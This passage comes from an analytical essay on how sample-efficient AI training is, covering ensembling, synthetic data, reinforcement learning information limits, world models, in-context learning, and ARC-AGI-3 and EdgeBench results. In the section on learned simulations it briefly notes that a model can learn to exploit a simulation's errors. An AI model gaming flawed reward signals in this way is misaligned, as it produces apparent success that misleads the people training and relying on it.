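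Methods that discourage this are called regularisation. Kim and colleagues used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Weights that many different sentences push in the same direction keep recovering, while those that help with only one sentence fade. Their larger models did best with about 30 times the usual weight decay. At that setting, the models could use twice as many passes over the data, larger models again outperformed smaller ones, and the largest achieved a 2.1-fold data saving.

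Ensembling reduces the errors that remain. The developer trains several models on the same text from different random starting points and averages their predictions. Suppose the right answer to a numerical question is 10, and two models guess 7 and 12. Their squared errors are 9 and 4, which average 6.5. The average guess is 9.5, and its squared error is only 0.25. For squared errors, with $f_k$ the guess of model $k$, $\bar f$ the average of $K$ guesses and $y$ the right answer, this always works out as

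$$(\bar f - y)^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (f_k - y)^2 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (f_k - \bar f)^2$$

The last term is the spread of the guesses, which is 6.25 in the example. An ensemble therefore gains from models that are individually good but wrong in different ways. Kim and colleagues cite a theory of why models trained on the same text differ usefully. It holds that when there are several clues to the right answer, a single model tends to rely on one of them, and models with different starting points rely on different ones.

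With five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, the data saving reached 3.75 times. The more widely quoted figure of 5.17 is an extrapolation to infinitely many, infinitely large models. Such savings also sound more dramatic than they are, because loss falls slowly as the amount of text grows. In these experiments, the loss that more text could still remove was roughly proportional to the amount of text raised to the power −0.23, so cutting that loss by a third counts as a data saving of nearly six times.

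Kim and colleagues also trained a single 300-million-parameter model on text generated by an ensemble of eight models. It kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement, so users need not run eight models for every answer. The data saving stayed about the same in experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens. When they applied their methods to mathematical text in a later stage of training, they needed 17.5 times less of it than ordinary continued training did.

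Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is an open contest built on the same idea. Participants get 100 million tokens and unlimited computation, and the lowest loss on new text wins. In March 2026 Q Labs reported a tenfold data saving from an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total. In June, *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) raised the saving to 12.9-fold with a method that needs less computation to produce each member of the ensemble. Every two passes through the data, they save a copy of the model, then raise the learning rate to push the model away from its current solution and let it settle on another. Each new copy also learns from the previous copy's predictions. They then use a small amount of text that no copy has trained on to set each copy's weight in the average.

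Mandal and colleagues' published losses show how the saving builds up. The savings are measured against nanochat, a small public training program, given larger amounts of text. Those in the first two rows come from applying their interpolation method to their losses.

| Training on 100 million tokens | Passes in total | Loss | Data saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, single pass | 1 | 3.802 | 2.3 times |
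| One model, repeated passes | 4 | 3.365 | 4.0 times |
| Eight separate models, averaged | 256 | 3.048 | 10.0 times |
| New method, 128 saved copies | 256 | 3.003 | 12.0 times |
| New method, 480 saved copies | 960 | 2.987 | 12.9 times |

A factor of 2.3 appears before the model has read anything twice, so it reflects a difference between the contest's model and nanochat. The rise from 2.4 to 12.9 isn't a single series, because the contest's first records, 2.4 and 5.5 times, used a different reference model.

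Most of the remaining saving takes a lot of computation. In the last row, the models process 96 billion tokens of repeated text to match a nanochat model that had 1.29 billion tokens to learn from, about 75 times as much. Going from 256 to 960 passes added only 8% to the saving. The result is still a weak model. The best ensemble correctly answered 49% of a set of grade-school science questions, where guessing would get about 25%. If a 13-fold saving held for much larger models, it would cover roughly one of the four to six orders of magnitude between frontier models and people in the amount of language they need.

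### Synthetic text

A developer who runs out of text can also have a model write more. Kim and colleagues generated text from a 300-million-parameter model, mixed it with the original 200 million tokens, and trained a new model of the same size from scratch. The new model clearly outperformed the first. One explanation is that it combines what the first model learned with what it learns from the real text itself, starting from different random weights, which makes it something like an ensemble of two. In synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which Yang and colleagues proposed in 2025, a model learns how related documents in the original collection differ and then writes new ones on the same pattern.

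Synthetic text from a stronger model has to be counted differently. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training computation. Its teacher had already been trained on the full body of text, so counting only the student's training text leaves out part of what it took to reach those capabilities.

Other researchers have tried training data that contains no language. Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained models on cellular automata, grids of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. To predict the next grid, a model has to work out the rule from the earlier ones, and the researchers hoped that practice at this would help it learn language later. After 164 million tokens of these grids and then ordinary pretraining, their largest model had 5.7% lower perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is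 about the next token.

Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, repeated one of these experiments and found a similar gain of 5.4%. They then changed the size of the random numbers that represent each token before training begins. This change alone improved the model that had never seen a grid by 9.0%, and the grids' advantage disappeared. The grids still helped when real text was limited to 50 or 100 million tokens and the extra training came on top of the usual amount. But when both methods used the same total computation, repeating the real text led to a lower loss every time. The models also quickly lost their skill on the artificial data once they moved on to language.

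So the artificial data may teach something useful to a learner with very little text, though far less than the original result suggested. A poorly tuned comparison can easily be mistaken for evidence of a better way of learning. In this case a 5% gain disappeared because of one setting, and models from different years differ in hundreds of settings.

### What it would take to state a yearly rate

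Nobody has yet measured how fast sample efficiency in pretraining improves, and the 8-month trend measures something else. The fixed-text experiments do measure sample efficiency, but they compare methods available at about the same time, and most of those methods are old. The formula for ensembles, for example, dates from 1995. Developers could ignore such techniques while new text was easy to get, so the savings of 4 to 13 times seem to come from a backlog that the field can use up only once. Q Labs reached its tenfold saving within a few weeks of starting the contest, and extending that pace for even a year would give an absurd forecast.

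To find a rate of improvement, researchers could train the best public recipe of each year since 2018 on each of several fixed bodies of text, of perhaps 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens. They would have to tune every recipe afresh at every size, because one setting affected the cellular automata result, and exclude synthetic text written by any model trained on other data. Each recipe's score would be the amount of text that the 2018 recipe needs to match it. This is close to what *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) calls effective tokens, the amount of fresh text that gives the same performance in a single pass.

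Testing with both unlimited computation and a fixed budget would be more informative than testing with only one, since a frontier developer can't easily pay 75 times more for training. Some of the text should come from a language or field that the designers of the recipes never used for tuning. A method that has become better only at learning from English web pages would do badly on that text, and this kind of improvement matters least for a forecast about unfamiliar situations.

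Until someone does this, a forecaster could assume that new recipes reduce the text needed by about 10% a year, plus a one-time reduction of 4 to 13 times for developers willing to pay for the extra computation. Both figures come from models far smaller than those at the frontier, and large developers may already have made part of the one-time reduction. The one-time reduction probably matters more over the next few years than the yearly rate, because a fourfold reduction would take about thirteen years at 10% a year.

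## What it costs to teach a skill by practice

Pretraining gives a model some ability at almost anything people write about. To make it reliable at a particular kind of work, developers have it practise through reinforcement learning. They often choose tasks with verifiable rewards, where a program can check each attempt, such as maths problems with known answers or code that must pass tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI, describes one such training run in detail.

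Each round of that run began with 32 questions. The model wrote 16 attempts at each one, and because a language model chooses its words partly at random, the attempts differed. A program compared each final answer with the correct one and ignored the reasoning in between. The training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), then compared each attempt with the others at the same question:

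$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Apart from a separate reward for formatting, $r_i$ is 1 if attempt $i$ passed and 0 if it failed, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how much the 16 results vary. The advantage $A_i$ determines how much the update raises the probability of that attempt's tokens, or lowers it if $A_i$ is negative. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each pass gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If only one attempt passed, its advantage would be 3.87, so a rare success has more influence. If all 16 attempts pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

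DeepSeek-AI ran 10,400 rounds of training, which works out at 5.3 million attempts on about 208,000 different questions. A student doing 20 questions a day would need about 28 years to attempt each one once. Over the training, the model's score on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

### How little each attempt teaches

A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, and less when the result is easy to guess in advance. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the average information per attempt is

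$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

An essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast website compares this with showing the model the right answer, which conveys $-\log_2 p$ bits if only one answer is right. The last column of the table gives the share of questions on which 16 attempts would include both a pass and a failure, as GRPO requires.

| Success rate | Bits from pass or fail | Bits from seeing the answer | Questions GRPO can use |
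|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 | 81% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 10 | 1.6% |

A model therefore learns least from practice on the tasks it is worst at. It also learns little from tasks it almost always completes. At a 99% success rate, the result of each attempt again carries only 0.08 bits of information, so going from competent to dependable takes a lot of practice.

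None of these numbers depends on how long the attempt took. At one bit each, all 5.3 million results of DeepSeek-AI's run would fit in 0.7 megabytes. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates that a model gains about 3 bits from each token for most of pretraining. In reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning, a model writes more than 10,000 tokens and gains at most one bit. For software tasks that take a person an hour and a half, Ord guesses that each attempt takes a million tokens. On his figures, pretraining provides between 30,000 and 3 million times as much information per token as reinforcement learning does.

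Ord himself points out several weaknesses in this argument. The figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and a model may learn less than either. Partial credit can raise the limit for practice. A bit of information about whether the task succeeded is also more useful than a bit about the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, bases his reply on that last point in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026). He says reinforcement learning often produces strong gains within ten rounds, while ten steps of pretraining achieve almost nothing. Developers have also tried training a model to imitate its own successful attempts token by token, which works less well even though it supplies far more bits from the same text. Millidge concludes that most of the bits in pretraining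 concern things that don't matter for the task, while the few bits from practice are all about success. He and Ord are partly measuring different things, since Ord counts information per unit of computation and Millidge focuses on how few updates a strong model needs.

Two experiments from 2026 measured this. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze a model with 7.6 billion weights and used GRPO to adjust only 13 added numbers, totalling 26 bytes. This raised the model's score on grade-school maths problems from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce worked answers token by token, reached 83% with the same 13 numbers. Some of the gain probably came from learning the expected answer format, because in a second series of runs the same model scored 88% before any training. But in that series, training 13 numbers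 also raised its average on six maths tests from 40% to 50%, compared with 55% when every weight was retrained.

Twenty-six bytes can't hold much mathematics, so the model must have had most of the ability already. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, tested what happens when a model lacks the knowledge it needs. They planted secret two-digit codes among the training tasks of a small model. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the information in the codes, and GRPO stored none. Even for codes that came up 64 times, at most 10 of the model's 1,536 guesses were right, too few for the reward to have much effect. On three-digit addition, which the model could mostly do beforehand, both methods reached about 95%. On that task, GRPO stored roughly a third as much information about its particular training examples as supervised fine-tuning did.

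*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning selects among capabilities the base model already has rather than teaching new ones. It finds that the useful changes affect only a few tokens in each answer, mostly where the base model's prediction of the next token was uncertain.

This distinction matters less for a risk forecast than it may seem. If a job has 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it will finish about one job in a million. If practice raises each step to 99%, it will finish 82% of them. The base model could already do every step some of the time, but an evaluator who tested whole jobs would have seen it almost always fail before training and usually succeed afterwards. The two experiments do rule out, at least for small models, practice as a source of facts or methods that the model almost never produces by chance.

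Researchers disagree about how expensive further progress through reinforcement learning will be. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates from OpenAI's benchmark results that using 10,000 times more computation for reinforcement learning improves a model as much as using 100 times more computation on each answer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that there is little data on this kind of scaling, and that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly.

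### What people contribute

GRPO gets no training signal from a task if every attempt fails. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that one published variant drops such tasks. A developer who needs the skill has to raise the success rate first, and usually pays people to help.

Experts write demonstrations, which the model imitates until some of its own attempts succeed. For work that no program can mark, such as a legal memo, they write rubrics that list what a good answer must contain. A rubric also gives a richer signal, since ten yes-or-no items added up to a score between 0 and 10 can carry up to 3.5 bits. Engineers build practice environments, such as a working copy of an accounting program where a model can make mistakes without harming anyone. Dwarkesh describes how specialised this work has become, with recruiters looking for people to convert old documents into polished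 Word files or draft realistic securities filings.

The best figures on this industry's size come from reporting by the news site The Information on Mercor, a company that recruits such experts. *The AI "data factory" behind OpenAI and Anthropic* (Qiezi, 2026), a Chinese summary of that reporting, puts Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $614 million. About 91% came from companies that build AI models, and Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to its contractors. By June, Mercor's revenue was running at $2 billion a year. A competitor, Handshake, reached nearly $1 billion a year before paying its contractors, up from at most $10 million twelve months earlier (The Information, *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*). The research firm SemiAnalysis puts the 2024 revenue of Scale AI, then one of the largest suppliers, above $1.4 billion.

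In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), announced a valuation of $20 billion and a network of more than five million experts. The size of the network is a poor measure of how much human work training takes. Two thirds of $614 million, shared among five million people, is about $80 each for six months, so most of them probably did little or no paid work.

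Training environments also cost money. Barber and Denain, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them within a year. Mercor bought Deeptune, a company that had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practise in.

Practice also requires computation. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that one task costs $480 in one training run, assuming 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each at $15 per million tokens, or $2,400 if developers use the task in five runs. Mechanize sells environments and has an interest in high figures, since a developer who spends that much on computation can afford to pay well for the task. Mechanize also attributes the 64 attempts to DeepSeek-AI's run, which used 16. With 16, the costs would be $120 and $600. Dwarkesh's figure of hundreds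 to thousands of attempts per task also looks high for that run, which made about 26 attempts at each question over 1.6 passes. Companies at the frontier may use more attempts.

Developers can recover these sums over billions of uses, but the sums are a poor guide to sample efficiency. Spending could grow because each skill takes more expert work or because developers are teaching many more skills, and revenue alone isn't enough to tell which.

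### How far a trained skill carries over

The total cost depends on how many skills need separate training. If practice at programming also made a model better at planning experiments, developers could skip much of the expert work needed to teach that skill.

Training on one task can improve performance on closely related tasks. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters to answer questions with a search tool, using one collection of questions. Across seven sets of test questions, six of them not used in training, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 9% to between 27% and 31%, and to 35% in the best run. But all seven sets require searching and then giving a short answer. Since the model started at 9%, it may mainly have learned to use the tool and keep to the format, which would help with all of them.

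DeepSeek-AI's model became strong at mathematics, programming contests and graduate-level science questions, but remained weak at writing and general factual questions. During training it began to write longer solutions and to stop and recheck its work, without any human demonstrations. Habits like rechecking could plausibly help in fields the model never practised. Tan and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Chu and colleagues, which found that supervised fine-tuning led to memorisation, while reinforcement learning led to better performance on unfamiliar versions of a task.

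Ord nevertheless expects transfer to get worse as developers rely more on practice. Pretraining on text about everything improved models at thousands of things nobody had in mind, from fashion advice to Ming dynasty politics, while practice improves the skills developers choose to train. He points to DeepMind's earlier game-playing programs, where training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. That precedent is weaker than it looks, because those programs started from scratch, whereas language models already have broad knowledge from pretraining.

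The Dwarkesh Podcast essay suggests a mechanism for narrow learning, in which models that excel in programming contests still leave foreseeable bugs in larger projects. In its attempts, a model often uses a shortcut that matches a familiar type of problem to a familiar solution, and the shortcut passes. The model rarely steps back to think about the whole project. Because the reward is the same for both approaches, the shortcut becomes more common with every round and the better habit disappears.

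Millidge agrees that reinforcement learning doesn't generalise far, but he thinks pretraining doesn't either, and only seems to because its text covers so much. On that view, developers can get breadth from practice too, by having models practise enough different tasks. Speaking to Dwarkesh Patel in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he described a future in which models excel at every task somebody has built a training environment for, and at little else. He called it unlikely, because reinforcement learning already shows some generalisation.

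None of these results measures transfer between distant fields. A good test would be to give one of two copies of a model extensive practice in fields such as programming and mathematics, then count how many attempts each copy needs to reach the same standard in laboratory planning. If the practised copy needed a tenth as many, reinforcement learning would be making models more sample-efficient. If both needed about the same number, every new skill would require its own full course of practice, and forecasters could learn a good deal about next year's capabilities from the skills for which developers are buying training environments this year.

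### Practising inside a learned simulation

A founder whose company fails learns much more than that it failed, such as which customers hesitated and which supplier was late. In model-based reinforcement learning, a program can also use such details. It learns to predict what will happen after each possible action, so it can learn from every step of an attempt, whether or not the attempt succeeds. The resulting simulation, often called a world model, lets the program try out actions without taking them in the real environment.

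EfficientZero V2, which Wang and colleagues published in 2024, learns a compressed simulation of an Atari game. Before each move, it tries a limited number of actions in the simulation, focusing on the promising ones. It also relearns from old experience using its improved model. After about two hours of play per game, it beat the human reference score on 15 of 26 games. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the human reference scores 1, its median was 1.29 and its mean 2.43, so very high scores on a few games account for much of the mean. It did badly at some games where rewards come only after long exploration and a person would guess from the picture what to look for.

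Dreamer 4, by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), learned a simulation of Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing, with their mouse and keyboard actions. It then practised inside the simulation, with no live play. When tested in the real game, it managed to find diamonds, which takes thousands of actions in the right order. An earlier approach that imitated human players did less well with 100 times as much data. With all the video but only 100 hours of recorded actions, Dreamer 4 still learned most of what it needed to predict an action's effects.

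Developers of language models have so far made little use of learned simulations. They have less need for them in programming, because running the code is cheap and gives the true result, while a learned simulation can contain errors that the model learns to exploit. Learned simulations are more promising where each real attempt is slow or expensive, as in a chemistry laboratory. Nobody has yet shown one that covers close to the range of situations language models handle.

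Steven Byrnes objects to counting only real games as practice. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, trained on about 40 million games against itself. Byrnes says that if AlphaZero turned out to need only 100 real games to learn the rules and could have simulated the rest, he would find that interesting but would still consider the 40 million essential to understanding how it learns. People don't seem to practise on that scale in their heads, and they mostly don't take in anything new while replaying a memory.

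Imagined practice should count when comparing learning algorithms with the brain, or when estimating how much computing power a human-like learner would require. A program that needs two hours of play and an enormous number of imagined moves has not matched a person who needs two hours of play and a little thought. But a forecaster who wants to know how soon a system could master a skill that offers few chances to practise should count the real attempts, because a developer can generate imagined ones with computing power. That count is only as reliable as the simulation used for the imagined attempts, which the system has to learn from real experience of something similar.

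## Learning inside the context window

A model can also learn without any change to its weights, because every token it writes depends on the text already in its context window. If a user explains that a "glorp" is a spoon with a bent handle, the model can use the word correctly in its next sentence.

Attention, the part of a Transformer that makes this possible, compares the current position in the text with earlier positions and draws information from those that match. The simplest use is copying. If a story has mentioned Zadok Prenn once, the next time "Zadok" appears the model can find the earlier mention and predict "Prenn", even if that name never appeared in the training data. Attention can also match by meaning, so a model can work out a rule from three worked examples and apply it to a fourth. Models that reason in writing can also learn from their own actions by writing down a guess,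 trying something, reading the result and revising the guess.

### A fast learner built by a slow one

The ability to learn inside the context window develops during pretraining because documents differ from one another. A model predicts the second half of a manual better if it has learned the manual's odd vocabulary from the first half, so training strengthens the weights that help it learn this way.

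Imagine training a model on millions of short documents, each listing the tosses of a different coin. The coins are biased, and every chance of heads from 0 to 100% is equally common. After $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, the best estimate of the chance that the next toss lands heads is

$$\frac{h+1}{n+2}$$

so three heads in a row should raise the estimate from 50% to 80%. Training may take millions of coins to move the weights to this rule. But the finished model can then estimate the bias of a new coin from a handful of tosses, without any change to its weights. There are two learners here. The outer learner adjusts the weights slowly over the whole of training, and the inner learner works quickly on whatever is in the window.

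The inner learner's estimates depend on which coins the outer learner was trained on. If every training coin had a chance of heads between 45% and 55%, three heads in a row would raise the best estimate to only about 50.5%, and no run of heads could raise it above 55%, even if the coin had two heads.

People who expect current methods to go far point out that the wasteful outer stage only has to happen once. Sceptics reply that developers have to repeat it when a situation is really new, like the two-headed coin. The paper that introduced *ARC-AGI-3* sides with the sceptics, arguing that models reason well only in fields that their pretraining covered and where a program can check answers exactly, and that human reasoning has no such limits.

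The paper also suggests that the outer learner did most of the learning for the two earlier ARC benchmarks, which were sets of coloured-grid puzzles. A developer can generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on the solutions until it has little left to learn during the test. When Google's Gemini 3 was given one of these puzzles as a grid of numbers, it called the number 3 green in its reasoning. This matches the benchmark's colour code, which the prompt had not mentioned.

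### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test the inner learner on problems that training has not covered. Of its 135 hand-made games, 25 are open to anyone. ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet co-founded to run the benchmark, keeps 55 for testing commercial models and 55 for a contest. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most five keys, an undo button and a click. The player is told only that this is a game and that the goal is to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

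The score for a level compares the moves a successful person needed, $h$, with the moves the AI system needed, $a$:

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

If a person needs 10 moves and the system needs 100, the system scores 1%. Because the ratio is squared, even twice the human number of moves scores only 25%. ARC Prize ends an official run after five times the human median, so a completed level scores at least about 4%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, a system that completes only the first three can score at most 40%. Thinking does not lower the score, because only moves that affect the game count.

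About ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. $h$ originally came from the second-best player on each level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that one lucky early choice could therefore set the standard for everyone else. ARC Prize switched to the median among players who completed the level, and let a level score up to 115% so that one weak level would not drag down the score for an otherwise excellent game. These changes raised scores by about half a point.

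ARC Prize describes the benchmark as 100% solvable by humans, which doesn't mean that a typical person gets 100%. In its records for the public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on these games. The games held back for testing are harder.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

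In March 2026 the best frontier model scored 0.5%. That spring, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings of two models that did no better. The models usually saw what a move did but couldn't turn it into a rule for the whole game. In one game, Opus 4.7 noticed by its sixth move that one key turned a bucket and another poured paint, but it never combined the two actions to copy the target picture. GPT-5.5 mistook another game for Breakout, much as people in the princess game had walked straight to the wrong goal. In a third, Opus 4.7 cleared the first level in 37 moves with a wrong idea of what clicking did, carried that idea into the second level and got stuck.

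The next table combines ARC Prize's own pages with contest coverage from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every model and keeps only the model's visible notes between moves. The other harness also keeps the model's private reasoning.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
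| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Smaller models have not made the same jump. In ARC Prize's *Results*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 78% on the second ARC benchmark and 5.8% on the third, while Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 61% and 2.8%. These scores fit the paper's suggestion that a model can do well on the older puzzles with little ability to learn something new. Alternatively, these models may be able to learn but lose track over a long game.

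One contest entry supports the second explanation. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an open model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to run on a single graphics card. The system tries a few moves at a time to test a guess, then writes confirmed rules, failed guesses and any reusable code into files it can read later. The test games do not change its weights. It scored 75.6% on the contest's public leaderboard. But Frieder designed the system for this benchmark, and reinforcement learning had already adjusted the weights of one submitted version, so part of the score comes from preparation for this kind of game.

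### What the harness changes

When OpenAI looked into GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result, it found that the standard harness deleted the model's reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and short notes about them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Each picture of the game has 4,096 cells, and OpenAI's models read roughly one token per cell, so a window of that size holds about 40 pictures.

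OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and, instead of deleting old messages, used compaction, in which the model summarises the older part of its record and continues from the summary. On the public games, the same model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. The low score had measured how well the model could play with most of its memory missing.

GPT-6 Astra shows the same effect at a higher level. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results at six settings for how much the model reasons. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard harness. When the model could keep and build on its earlier reasoning, they ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%, so the setting hardly mattered. The run that scored 99.9% also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000 for the best standard run.

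ARC Prize defends the standard harness by arguing that it treats all companies alike and that a future general intelligence should manage with only its own notes. OpenAI responds that its customers use the model with these settings switched on. Chollet told The Decoder, a news site, that different settings may make comparisons less equal, but that he accepts them if companies clearly report their settings and costs. OpenAI's argument is the better one for a risk forecast, because someone who wanted to cause harm would use whatever settings work best.

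That argument doesn't extend to harnesses that people design for particular games. ARC Prize tested a Duke University harness with Claude Opus 4.6. It raised the score from 0 to 97% in one game but left it at 0 in another, probably because the harness included a strategy that suited only the first. ARC Prize also published a program that gets 100% on every public game by replaying recorded human moves. NVIDIA (2026) reported in August that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%, apparently on the public games, so that result is weak evidence of how the system would handle an unfamiliar one.

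### Fewer moves than people, at a higher price

GPT-6 Astra, run at its highest setting with its reasoning kept, needed fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could finish the games.

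In the recordings, the model does this by describing each game in a compact notation of its own, which lists where objects are, how they interact and which moves to make in which order. One note records the turn, the player's coordinates and facing direction, and that the player is carrying nothing. In a separate test where it could run code, the model wrote a program to find its way through a maze, then others to fight guards, predict patrols and check its predictions against what happened.

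The comparison with people has some weaknesses. The testers earned $5 for each game they finished and nothing extra for using fewer moves, so many may have clicked around freely. They also had no notepad and only about 20 minutes per game. The model wasn't told that moves counted either, but it had no time limit for thinking before each one. Move counts also leave out computation, just as counts of real attempts leave out imagined practice.

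The move count leaves out cost. The $19,000 run covered 55 games, or about $340 each. ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game attempted, which comes to about $35 per finished game at the public games' 42% success rate, with the bonus included. The model therefore cost roughly ten times as much. But having to spend $340 to master an unfamiliar system would not prevent most harms a forecaster might worry about.

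ARC Prize says that the result is a step towards generalisation, not proof of general intelligence. The games have fixed rules, a definite goal and no chance events, and ARC Prize says they lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. It plans to release a fourth benchmark, about inventing new ideas, in early 2027. Models may also have practised on similar games, since the first three appeared in July 2025 and any developer could have built thousands like them for training. The score can't be used to tell whether anyone did, although the differences between the public and hidden games make such practice less useful than it was for the older puzzles.

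Even so, the result weakens the strongest sceptical claim, that today's kind of model cannot learn an unfamiliar system from little experience. Frontier models can do so when the system is small, gives immediate feedback and behaves the same way every time.

### Learning over a working day

*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's research group Seed, tests learning on longer and messier work. Its 134 tasks include scientific data analysis, large software projects, legal and financial documents, computer-checked proofs and video games. Human experts spent an average of 57 hours on a task. An agent works on each task for at least 12 hours. It can run its own tests at any time and submit its work to a hidden judge that returns a score or comments.

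Progress on single tasks is irregular, with long plateaus and sudden jumps. Averaged over all the tasks, the best score so far follows a smooth curve:

$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{b}}$$

Here $t$ is the time worked, $S_{\max}$ is the ceiling the score approaches, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time at which it reaches half that ceiling, and $b$ measures how steep the rise is. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the five models tested over the full 12 hours, averaged 39.0 out of 100 after two hours, 45.7 after four and 51.3 after twelve. The curve matches these published scores to within 0.3 points with a ceiling of 55, a midpoint of 48 minutes and a $b$ of 0.97. If the score kept following that curve, another 12 hours would add fewer than two points.

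ByteDance derives the curve from an idea about how tasks fit together. Let $x$ be the share of the ceiling that the agent has reached. Each solved part of a task helps with the parts next to it, so progress should depend both on how much the agent has solved and on how much is left:

$$\frac{dx}{d \log t} = b\,x(1-x)$$

Solving this equation gives the curve above. The logarithm comes from assuming that each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching an agent has to do. The equation may be right, but the fit is weak evidence for it. Three other S-shaped curves fit almost equally well, with typical errors of about 0.40 points, compared with 0.39 for this one. A curve of best scores so far also can never fall, whether or not the agent is learning. The formula is more useful for prediction. When fitted to the first six and a half of the 12 hours, it forecast the rest to within a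 point.

### Does learning speed double every three months?

*EdgeBench* also reports that learning speed has been doubling about every three months. ByteDance chose 18 tasks on which different models started with similar scores, around 7 out of 100, and measured how many points each model gained in two hours. The gain rose about eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Those two models alone would imply a doubling every 74 days. The three-month figure comes from a line through the two best models at each date.

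This trend doesn't directly give a forecaster sample efficiency, because it measures points per two hours of clock time. By the curve above, Opus 4.8 would score about 30 after one hour and 39 after two. If faster chips let it do two hours' work in one, its measured learning speed would rise even though it learned no more from each result. Newer models may also know more. Similar scores on a first attempt don't rule this out, because some knowledge becomes useful only after feedback has shown what is wrong. For example, a model that knows a lot about signal processing can fix a faulty filter as soon as the judge points to it.

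ByteDance reports that later models turned a larger share of their submissions into improvements, and that outside the GPT family newer models did not submit more often. So some of the gain probably reflects better use of each result, not just greater speed. A graph of score against the number of results an agent had seen would show how much. The gain in points also can't keep doubling for long, because an agent that starts at 7 points can gain at most 93. Even a gain of 3 points would reach that limit after five doublings, or about 15 months.

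### How much of the gain is learning

An agent that keeps trying will sometimes do better by luck. To separate luck from learning, ByteDance tested Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks under two setups, each allowing twelve hours per task. The model either worked continuously, keeping its files and feedback, or made six fresh two-hour attempts, of which only the best counted. It scored 43.0 when working continuously and 36.1 with fresh starts.

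The agent gained 6.9 points, about a sixth of its final score, from carrying its experience past the two-hour mark. This figure underestimates the total learning, because each fresh attempt also learned for two hours. It may overestimate the learning after that point, because the continuous run kept its half-finished work as well as what it had found out, and that work would help even an agent that remembered no lessons from it. ByteDance could separate the two effects by giving a fresh agent the notes but not the work.

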